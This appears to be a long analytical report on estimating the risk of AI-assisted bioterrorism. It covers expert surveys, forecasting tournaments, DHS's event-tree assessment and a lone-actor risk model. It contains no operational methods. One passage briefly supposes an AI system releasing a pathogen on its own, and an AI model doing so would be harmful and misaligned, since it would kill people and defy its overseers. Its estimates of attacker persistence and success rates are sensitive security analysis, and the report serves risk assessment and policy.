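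A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another has happened, such as an epidemic in 2028 if AI matches expert virologists in 2026. The difference between the conditional and unconditional forecasts includes more than the effect of that one ability. Someone who imagines such a capable AI may also imagine better design tools and cheaper laboratory robots, and raise their estimate because of those.

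In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* because it lets people correct misunderstandings about definitions and makes them less likely to defer to someone senior. But people can also converge on a mistake, so agreement in the last round doesn't prove that the group is right.

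Finally, someone has to combine the forecasts into a single estimate. Suppose five forecasters put the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Minimum expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle answer | 0.3% | 300 |
| Geometric mean | The fifth root of the five answers multiplied together | 0.27% | 270 |
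| Mean | The sum of the answers divided by five | 2.3% | 2,300 |

The mean is almost eight times the median because one person forecast 10%. Without that forecast, the mean would be 0.35%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. If the lowest forecaster had said 0.00005%, the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.11%, while the median would have stayed the same and the mean would hardly have changed.

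Whether to use the mean or the median depends on why the highest forecaster disagrees. An analyst who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because there is then a one-in-five chance that the risk really is 10%. If the 10% probably came from a misreading of the question, the median is better. The Institute reports medians, but many other researchers report means, so their results can differ greatly even when the forecasters' opinions are identical.

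### The Lugar survey

Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a survey to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. The 79 who estimated the chance of a major biological attack within ten years gave a median of 20% and a mean of 32.6%. Three of them put the chance below 4%, and four put it at 97% or more.

Lugar wanted to draw attention to the spread of dangerous weapons, and he warned readers that his survey was not a scientific poll. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that most authors who cited the survey left out this warning. A list of citations from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) includes a paper that gave 32.6% as the chance of a biological attack on the United States, although Lugar's question did not mention any country.

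Booker and colleagues also criticize how Lugar presented the answers. His charts group together every answer above zero and below 10%, which hides the most important disagreement about a rare event, since 9% is 900 times 0.01%. He wrote that experts thought a biological attack slightly more likely than a nuclear one over five years, but the means were 19.7% and 16.4%, too close to support a ranking when individual answers varied so much. More than 30% of respondents put the ten-year chance of a radioactive "dirty bomb" attack between 50% and 60%. Some may have thought the odds were about even, but people also answer 50% when they don't know.

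Lugar's most alarming claim was that the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues couldn't work out where these numbers came from. One way to get close is to multiply the medians as though the four risks were independent. For ten years, this gives

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6) = 0.67, or 67%,

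and the same calculation for five years gives 48%. The match may be a coincidence, because Lugar himself wrote that the risks weren't independent and that no one could combine them this way.

Booker and colleagues report that none of these attacks had happened when they wrote, almost two decades later. The median respondent had given a biological attack only a 10% chance within five years. A writer at the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) was therefore unfair to that respondent in joking, in December 2009, that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. Even if the chance had stayed at 20% a decade, the probability of two decades without an attack would have been 64%. The absence of attacks is much stronger evidence against the forecasts of the four experts who were at least 97% sure of an attack within ten years.

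### Boddie's Delphi study and the 2022 tournament

Boddie, Watson and colleagues published *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* in *Science* in 2015, while the US government was reviewing risky research on pathogens. They argued that judging the security risk of such research requires first determining how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security and how open legitimate research is to misuse. These judgments are separate because an expert could think an attack likely but expect the attacker to use decades-old methods, in which case restricting new research would achieve little.

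The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Only 14 of the experts specialized in biological risk. Participants first forecast alone and then discussed their answers in groups. The organizers rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants did not discuss the questions about pathogens causing extinction or killing at least a tenth of humanity, because the organizers were concerned that written arguments might give someone dangerous ideas. They answered those questions privately, before and after the tournament.

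The medians below come from Williams.

| Event | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths, expected number by 2050 | 1 | 2 |
| Non-state biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, expected number by 2050 | 0.038 | 0 |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
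| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters' first two answers imply that about one in 26 attacks with 1,000 deaths would reach 100,000. The power law for terrorist attacks in general gives one in 630. One in 26 corresponds to an α of about 1.7, which is close to the values fitted to natural epidemics. The superforecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers fit the view that biological attacks would vary in size more like natural epidemics than like other terrorist attacks.

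The experts' answers are harder to reconcile. Their median forecast was zero attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, whether by states or terrorists, yet they gave a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill about 80 million people. Accidents could explain part of the difference. Some experts may also have entered zero because the question asked for a number of events and they thought even one was unlikely. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with the ways a disaster could happen, or that some were thinking of a release by an AI system acting on its own, which the questions about states and terrorists didn't cover.

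The expert medians also come from very few people. Eight of the 14 specialists were graduate students, and only seven of the 14 answered the final private survey, so the 1% estimate for extinction is the middle of seven answers. The organizers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk. In a reply to a reader, Williams and the Institute said they would expect these experts to worry more about catastrophe than people at an ordinary health security conference.

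Discussion did not narrow the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens had fallen to about a tenth of its initial value, while the experts' had risen slightly.

An economic analysis, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), nevertheless treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, because the forecasters had good track records, heard from specialists and had incentives to do well. These are good reasons to prefer the tournament to Lugar's survey, but most of the superforecasters' track record concerns events months away, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to events decades away.

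### Conditional forecasts in the 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters for its 2025 study. Of the specialists, 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumptions and then for 13 scenarios in which tests in early 2026 had shown that AI had a particular ability.

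| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include keeping the most capable models proprietary, making them harder to trick into giving dangerous answers, and requiring DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. If an event killed the minimum of 100,000 people, reducing its annual probability from 1.25% to 0.4% would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. This estimate relies on the experts' judgment, since nobody has tested these measures against real attackers.

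Oddly, a high score on a written test led respondents to a higher estimate than AI enabling half of non-experts to make a virus, which is much closer to an attack. The difference is small and may be noise. Respondents may also have treated the test score as a sign of wider abilities, or may never have compared their two answers.

An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI has a given ability, must think that ability at most 20% likely, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already contributes the full 0.3%. Most participants did think AI was unlikely to reach that ability so soon. But the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. An expert who still stood by the conditional forecast should then have raised their estimate for 2028 to about 1.5%.

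Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3's result. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though their definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The survey included some different kinds of respondents, and some respondents may have trusted AI companies' safeguards or not known about o3's score. But perhaps people worry less about a test result once it has happened and no disaster has followed. The 1.5% figure is therefore a doubtful guide to how much forecasters think the risk has risen.

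### How widely forecasters disagree

Respondents to the survey by Parry and colleagues disagreed widely. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Even among the middle half, estimates could differ by a factor of up to 200.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after seeing the results of the Active Site trial, in which LLMs gave novices no significant help with laboratory work. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median among these 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers narrowed, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign that more information builds consensus. However, respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may have moved their estimates closer to the group's without learning anything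 about the risk.

Respondents also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found a large effect. If 25% of novices with LLMs finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of those with only the internet, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of those with LLMs finished, it would rise to 1.3%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would thus only about double the estimated risk, presumably because respondents thought most novices would still lack a motive or fail at another stage.

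Readers can't tell from those answers why one person says 0.005% and another says 1%. The person who says 0.005% may think that almost nobody wants to start an epidemic, in which case no laboratory trial will change their mind. If they instead think that novices can't do the work, a trial in which novices succeed should change it. Booker and colleagues recommend recording how experts reach their answers, which would help analysts find out what evidence might settle the disagreement.

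### The 12% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks

Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 AI experts in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. According to a report quoted in MIT News, the experts saw a 12% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and "mass-harm capabilities" by 2030, assuming efforts to reduce the risk. This estimate received wide attention in 2026. It is 40 times the Institute's 0.3%, but the two groups were estimating different things.

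| | Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An epidemic that people start, deliberately or by accident | Harm from using AI for cyberattacks or weapons of any kind |
| Minimum harm | More than 100,000 deaths | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society |
| Period | One year, 2028 | Five years, to late 2030 |
| Assumption | None | Practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks |
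| Respondents | Specialists in biology and biosecurity | AI experts who had expertise in this risk |
| Summary | Median | Mean |

The difference in time period is the easiest to correct. A constant yearly chance of 2.5% adds up to 12% over five years, which reduces the gap to a factor of about eight. The other differences can't be corrected this way. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count towards the 12%, while an accidental laboratory leak that killed 200,000 people without any help from AI would count only towards the 0.3%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about biological weapons separately, so we can't extract their experts' estimate for bioterrorism.

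MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm, including damage to democratic norms and loss of privacy as well as deaths and financial losses, so experts who gave similar probabilities may have had different disasters in mind.

The study also gives a 12% estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The two 12% estimates can't be added together, because AI help with a biological weapon could fall under either heading. Without the extra mitigation efforts, the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a "one-in-five chance" of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions", but omitted the possibility that the harm is purely financial.

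The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigation. The answer format may be partly responsible. Each expert divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and people who do this often give every level a few percentage points. An expert who thought the true chance was one in 10,000 would have had to give the catastrophic level only 0.01%. Saeri and colleagues accept that some biases may inflate the answers, and describe their numbers as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

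### Forecasts with known outcomes

The 2028 forecasts will be almost impossible to score even after 2028, because another year without the event would barely favor a forecast of 0.005% over one of 1%. Researchers therefore look at how well the same kinds of people forecast on questions that resolve sooner.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The tournament had 172 questions in total, and the 38 covered bioweapons among other subjects, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The results so far give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts of extinction, where their medians differ a hundredfold.

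Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, Parry and colleagues asked their respondents what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. Almost every group's estimate was far too high.

| | Internet only | LLM and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

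The biosecurity experts' median forecast fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly found that weapons scientists overlooked skills that had become habitual. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Superforecasters came closest to predicting how many novices would finish, but their medians imply that LLMs would double the success rate. The virologists' medians imply an increase of only a third, which is closer to the actual result of no increase. The relative change matters at least as much as the success rate itself for estimating how much AI adds to the risk.

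Parry and colleagues also identified the 15 respondents who did best on 12 questions about the trial. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. Their median probability for a human-caused epidemic in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. This is weak evidence that the lower estimate is more accurate, because all 12 questions concerned one experiment and a forecaster who happened to expect poor results would have done well on many of them.

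On the Virology Capabilities Test, forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Most participants in the Institute's 2025 survey thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030, at least five years later than it did. The two mistakes are compatible, because forecasters underestimated how soon AI would answer difficult questions about laboratory work but overestimated how much access to AI would help a beginner do the work in 2025.

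These errors suggest that forecasters neither always exaggerate what AI can do nor always underestimate it. Underestimating how fast AI improves would make an estimate of the risk too low, and overestimating how much it helps novices would make the estimate too high. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so there is no reason to think that they cancel out and leave forecasts of attacks about right. The two surveys also had different respondents, so some people may consistently overestimate AI while others consistently underestimate it.

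Neither result tests forecasters' beliefs about motive, so better scores on questions about AI would mainly justify more trust in the part of a forecast that concerns skill. After seeing the first trial's results, the median respondent expected that if Active Site repeated the trial, 7% of novices with LLMs would finish using 2026 models and 11% using 2030 models. Repeat trials could show whether forecasters have corrected their earlier mistake or now underestimate what AI can teach.

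## Whether numerical probabilities convey false precision

In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Critics call such a number falsely precise because it may have more digits than the evidence supports, hide how much the experts disagree, or sway decisions just because it looks scientific. These complaints need separate answers, since rounding the number would still hide the disagreement, and even publishing every response wouldn't show that any of them is right.

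### The US government's event tree

The US government has tried to assess bioterrorism by multiplying experts' probabilities. A presidential directive of April 2004 required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, and completed its first assessment in January 2006, according to the National Research Council. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk to help officials decide which defenses to fund.

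An event tree divides an attack into stages, such as the choice of a target, and lists the possible outcomes of each stage. Experts give every outcome a probability, which can depend on what happened earlier. A scenario is one path through the tree, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. For example, a scenario with three outcomes of 10%, 20% and 50% probability has a probability of 1%. DHS multiplied each scenario's probability by its expected deaths and added up the results for each agent.

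According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, DHS's tree had 17 stages and, in theory, up to 350 million paths for each agent. It was built from at least 5,448 probabilities. Many paths ended early, but the largest tree for a single agent still had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and killed tens of thousands of people or more.

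### What the reviewers rejected

DHS asked the National Research Council of the US National Academies to check the method behind its bioterrorism risk assessment. In 2008 the council advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

The committee objected in part to unsupported detail. DHS's models of how diseases spread needed data that didn't exist for any agent on the list. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), all five of whom had served on the committee, write in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that this gave an illusion of precision.

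DHS also collected a range around each probability and drew 500 sets of probabilities from those ranges. The committee showed that this sampling didn't change the overall distribution of deaths, which depends only on the average probabilities. If experts think an outcome's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the result is the same as if they had said 20%. Readers could still have used the ranges to see how unsure the experts were. But DHS had asked groups of experts for a consensus, and most of the experts came from Battelle, so the ranges couldn't show who disagreed or why.

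Another problem was that DHS published only relative risks. It divided each agent's expected deaths by the total for all agents, without disclosing the total. The National Research Council committee imagined an inexpensive alarm that detected biological agents and cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds. Despite this major success, none of the numbers in DHS's ranking would change. The committee suspected that DHS had withheld the total to make its results seem less stark.

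The mathematics also contained disputed errors. If each successful attack has a 90% chance of leading to another, the expected number of attacks is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. DHS's formula gave 1.25, and the formula that Battelle offered as a correction gave 91. The 90% was the committee's example, so these errors don't show how far the published rankings were wrong.

The committee's most important objection was that DHS treated terrorists' choices like equipment failures. Experts estimated in advance how likely terrorists were to choose each agent. If scientists then discovered that one agent was far deadlier than previously thought, terrorists might come to prefer it, but its probability in the model would not change. The committee wanted DHS to model attackers' goals and calculate their choices from those. It also discussed exercises in which a team plays the attacker.

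The committee still concluded that probability theory was suited to the task and that DHS needed no alternative to it. It also wanted DHS to publish the actual probabilities and death tolls, because officials need a sense of their size even if nobody can state them exactly. People who cite the review as a case against quantifying bioterrorism overlook one of its main recommendations.

Parnell and colleagues make a weaker argument that an analyst who had multiplied the small probabilities of al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and choosing planes would have dismissed the September 11 attacks as insignificant. This is true of that one scenario, but an event tree adds up all the scenarios. If a group is certain to attack and is equally likely to choose any of ten targets and ten methods, each combination has a probability of 1%, but together they add up to 100%.

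Multiplying the average probabilities for each stage can also make the total too low when attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of clearing each of six stages, while the others have a 10% chance. The average chance at each stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these averages gives 1.6%, but about 27% of attackers would succeed, nearly all of them skilled. Adding decimal places to the 50% would not fix this 17-fold error. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* addresses the problem by estimating the probabilities separately for each skill level.

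### DHS's reply

DHS (2008) objected to a draft of the review. It called the main finding philosophical and admitted only one mathematical error, which it said had not affected the results. It pointed out that the committee had found the method adequate but incomplete in its interim report. DHS also said that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. That is modest support, because two analyses by the same agency may share mistaken assumptions.

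DHS had a better reply on terrorists' choices. It said intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities, and that a committee member had accepted in a meeting that analysts could do this. It also argued that the committee's alternative assumed attackers know which choices will kill the most people, which even the US government, with its advanced models, can't always predict. A model with such well-informed attackers could exaggerate the risk. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) had already criticized assessments of bioterrorism for emphasizing worst cases and giving little weight to what is known about real adversaries.

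### Attackers who adapt

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, developed its objection with the risk analyst Tony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). They point out that a terrorist's response to an estimate can make it wrong. If a government ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and a terrorist who sees the ranking avoids the top two, the attacks the government called most likely become the least likely. A terrorist can also make an estimate come true by copying whichever attack the government thinks would work best. Something like this may have happened when its enemies' warnings about biological weapons drew al-Qaeda to them.

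Even a secret estimate can mislead the government that makes it. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The government can defend heavily against one attack, which reduces that attack's death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which reduces either toll to 200,000. The attacker picks whichever attack seems more likely to work, but may be able to learn more before choosing. The table gives the expected deaths.

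| What the attacker can find out first | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would succeed (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

An analyst who uses only the 30% and 60% will defend against B. That is right if the attacker learns nothing, but not if the attacker can discover that B would fail and switch to A. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defense with the fewest expected deaths in the worst case, which here means defending lightly against both. The government's mistake comes from leaving out what the attacker might learn. It doesn't come from false precision, because the probabilities of success are exactly right in this example.

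This criticism is strongest when a government must decide which targets or agents to defend against. It applies less to an estimate of the yearly chance of any human-caused epidemic, because an attacker who switches from one disease to another doesn't change the total much. It still matters for judging AI safeguards. If an attacker blocked by one company's safeguard uses another company's model instead, the safeguard prevents less harm than its test results suggest.

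### Estimates that nobody can check

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded in *Rare Events* (2009) that nobody can validate a model that predicts extreme attacks of a kind that has never happened, and that governments shouldn't rely on unvalidated models. Predicting terrorism is especially hard because it requires a theory of human behavior, and theories of human behavior are usually less reliable than theories in physics.

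*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies similar reasoning to AI. Its method multiplies the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from a success. Analysts can compare all three with records of real cyberattacks and correct their mistakes, but they can't observe any of them for sophisticated biological attacks. Structured interviews can make experts' estimates more consistent, but can't test them against attacks that never happened. The paper therefore proposes a numerical threshold for cyberattacks but not for biological risk.

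The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of probabilities that others have no good reason to accept. They wrote that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgment. They thought human extinction caused by AI had no suitable past cases and no such theory, which left only judgment.

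Analysts have more evidence for estimating the risk of bioterrorism than the risk of extinction. They can draw on failed plots, state programs, natural epidemics and laboratory trials, although none of these gives the probability directly. They can also test parts of an estimate, as the Active Site trial did with forecasts of novices' laboratory work. But no trial can measure how many people want to start an epidemic, so that part of the estimate will probably remain a matter of judgment.

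Verbal estimates have the same validation problem as numerical ones. Nobody can check the claim that AI-enabled bioterrorism is "very unlikely" against attacks that never happened. If JASON's standard rules out an estimate of 0.3%, it also rules out the confident assurance that the risk is negligible. Scholars can also disagree widely without disputing a number. In *Predicting Peril or the Peril of Prediction?* (2011), Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University divided those who study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism into optimists, pessimists and pragmatists, who had drawn starkly different conclusions from the same few cases. He attributed this partly to their different assumptions about terrorists' motives and abilities.

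### What words hide

Words can hide differences in probability estimates even from the people who choose them. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the office responsible, later described what happened in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was surprised because he had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

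The problem is worse for rare events. On the scale that US intelligence agencies now use, the lowest label is "almost no chance" or "remote", which covers 1% to 5%. An analyst who wanted to describe a yearly chance of 0.3% would have to use that label or invent another. People would probably call both 0.005% and 1% "remote", although the second is 200 times the first.

A decision can imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a company declines to spend $100 million a year on a safeguard that would halve the risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. At $8 million per death prevented, the safeguard is worth buying if it prevents at least 12.5 expected deaths a year, which it would do if the yearly chance of the epidemic were at least 0.025%. By declining, the company is acting as though the chance is lower. It may never have considered the probability, or may not care about harm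 to others. But critics who knew the implied number could ask whether the company believes it.

### From geopolitical questions to a 0.3% event

The best evidence for using exact numbers comes from Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on geopolitical questions to match common verbal expressions, including those that intelligence agencies recommend. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, which suggests that rounding removed useful information.

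Philip Tetlock, a co-author, had earlier found that political experts forecast badly. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, cite that research as evidence that experts can't usefully predict what adversaries will do. The later tournament shows that many people can forecast some political events well, but it doesn't address Brown and Cox's point that an analyst can't account for facts only the terrorists know.

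Friedman and colleagues found that the benefit of precision didn't depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons, which makes the result more general. But the tournament's questions were still resolved soon enough to score, and the result offers little evidence that a forecaster can distinguish a 0.3% chance from a 0.03% chance.

That difference would barely change a forecaster's Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. If an event's true chance is 40%, forecasting 50% worsens the average score by 0.1², or 0.01. If the true chance is 0.3%, forecasting 3% worsens it by only 0.027², or about 0.0007, even though the forecast is ten times too high. A logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something that happens, treats the two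 errors about equally. Good Brier scores on ordinary questions are therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events.

Researchers could test how well forecasters judge small probabilities by asking them about many unrelated rare events. If forecasters gave each of 1,000 events a 0.3% chance, about three should happen. If about 30 happened, they would have underestimated the chances tenfold. This would be a much better test than waiting for an epidemic, though forecasters who are good at judging the chance of dam failures or coups might still be wrong about bioterrorism.

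The tournament supports asking forecasters for numerical probabilities and not rounding them, but it doesn't show that 0.3% is close to the truth.

### Do numbers carry undue authority?

The fear that officials trust any number too much has some support. Most authors who cited Lugar's survey left out his warning about the survey. The decimal in its average of 32.6% also made a rough collection of opinions look like a measurement.

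Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who received verbal ones. However, when participants made their own estimates, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. This suggests that forecasters need training and feedback more than officials need protection from numbers. The participants were judging hypothetical decisions in a survey, though, and an official who wants to justify a policy may use a number less carefully.

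### Choosing a remedy

Rounding is the simplest way to remove unsupported digits. Rounding an estimate to the nearest power of ten changes it by at most a factor of about three, which is small compared with the disagreement among respondents. But it can change a close decision. At $8 million per death, a 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people has an expected cost of $2.4 billion a year. Rounding 0.3% to 0.1% reduces this to $800 million, so a safeguard that removed the whole risk for $1 billion a year would no longer seem worthwhile. Analysts should therefore keep the original numbers in their calculations and round only the results they report.

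Ranges show disagreement better than single numbers do, if readers know what the ranges cover. The survey's range of 0.005% to 1% covers the middle half of respondents' estimates and is not anyone's 90% confidence interval, whereas Righetti's intervals describe his own uncertainty. A range can also hide a split between respondents who think almost nobody wants to start an epidemic and those who think many people would try. Publishing respondents' reasons along with their numbers would reveal the split. Raman and colleagues warn that for rare catastrophes the plausible range may be too wide to show where to set a threshold, and recommend adding a margin of safety and a qualitative assessment.

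The best way to keep a numerical estimate from carrying undue authority is to describe the quality of the evidence behind it. An analyst could write that an estimate of 0.3% comes mostly from judgment, that the evidence about laboratory skill includes a randomized trial, and that the evidence about motive is much weaker. The analyst could also say what would change the estimate, such as half the novices with LLMs finishing in a repeat of the trial. Officials would then know that the number is provisional and which result to watch for.

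Sometimes an official doesn't need to know which estimate is right. The table shows the value of a safeguard that halves the risk, assuming that an epidemic kills 100,000 people and that preventing a death is worth $8 million.

| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year | Yearly value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 5 | $20 million |
| 0.3% | 300 | $1.2 billion |
| 1% | 1,000 | $4 billion |

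A safeguard that costs $10 million a year is worth buying at all three probabilities, and one that costs $10 billion isn't worth buying at any of them. The disagreement matters only for safeguards that cost between $20 million and $4 billion. That range is wide, and a higher death toll would raise both ends of it, but officials can decide on safeguards outside it without waiting for experts to agree.

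For the cases in between, Brown and Cox's rule of preparing for the worst case makes the decision depend entirely on the highest estimate, so one alarmed expert could justify almost any expense. Using only the lowest estimate would let one unworried expert block almost any safeguard. An official therefore has to judge how plausible each estimate is, and a probability is a clear way to state that judgment.

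Narayanan and Kapoor preferred policies that would be useful even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible. Better monitoring for disease outbreaks is a good example, because it also helps against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. The approach works less well for restrictions on the biology questions an AI model will answer, since these hinder legitimate researchers and do little good if nobody is planning an attack. Officials considering such restrictions will still need an estimate of how likely an attack is.

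## A risk model that combines cases, base rates and surveys

Righetti estimates the yearly chance of a lone-actor epidemic attack, and the deaths to expect from such attacks, by multiplying six terms:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

The first three terms give the number of people who could make and release a virus if they tried. The attempt rate is the share of them who try in a given year. He does the calculation separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and for everyone else who could afford to try, then adds the results. A reader can check this model with a calculator, whereas DHS's event tree needed more than 5,000 probabilities.

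### Where the numbers come from

| Term | Main evidence | Righetti's rating of the available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | US statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world | High |
| Laboratory success | Surveys and interviews of specialists, plot histories | Low |
| Operational success | Success rates of past plots and other crimes | Medium |
| Attempt rate | Past plots, other kinds of violence, a survey | Low |
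| Chance of an epidemic | Mostly private conversations with experts | Low |
| Deaths in an epidemic | Sizes of natural epidemics | High |

About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant doctorate in the United States. Righetti counts only the most recent 16 years of graduates, since older ones may lack current skills. He assumes that 60% of them have enough money and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the whole world, which gives 87,000. He rounds this to 100,000, then raises it to 150,000 after checking it against private sources, so readers can't verify the last step.

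Laboratory success depends on how long someone keeps trying, and the model uses case studies most directly for this factor. Rose Hadshar estimated from public reports how many months of work went into 13 CBRN plots since the Second World War and 14 plots by lone attackers since 2001, most of which involved explosives.

| Still trying after | CBRN plots | Lone-attacker plots | Righetti's assumption |
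|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 67% | 32% |
| 6 months | 38% | 33% | 16% |
| 12 months | 23% | 7% | 8% |
| 24 months | 8% | 7% | 4% |

Righetti assumes that half of the remaining attackers drop out each time the length of the effort doubles. Most of the plots lasted longer than this dropout curve implies, even though arrests cut many of them short. But he suspects that people who give up early rarely appear in the records, and his survey respondents also expected less persistence than the plots suggest. He also checked the curve against data on diets and New Year's resolutions, which are at best a rough guide to how long terrorists persist.

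The survey also asked how likely a STEM graduate would be to succeed after different amounts of effort. The median answers were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Under Righetti's assumption, 16% of attackers last three months but not six, 8% last six months but not a year, and 8% last a year or more. The overall success rate is therefore

(16% × 0.8%) + (8% × 3.5%) + (8% × 7%) = 0.97%,

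which is close to the 1% he uses. More than half of the successes come from the few who last a year. With the persistence rates from the CBRN plots, the answer would be 2.2%.

His sources differ more on people with doctorates. The survey implies a success rate of 11%, while 12 experts consulted for a 2024 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience estimated 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals. He chose 20%.

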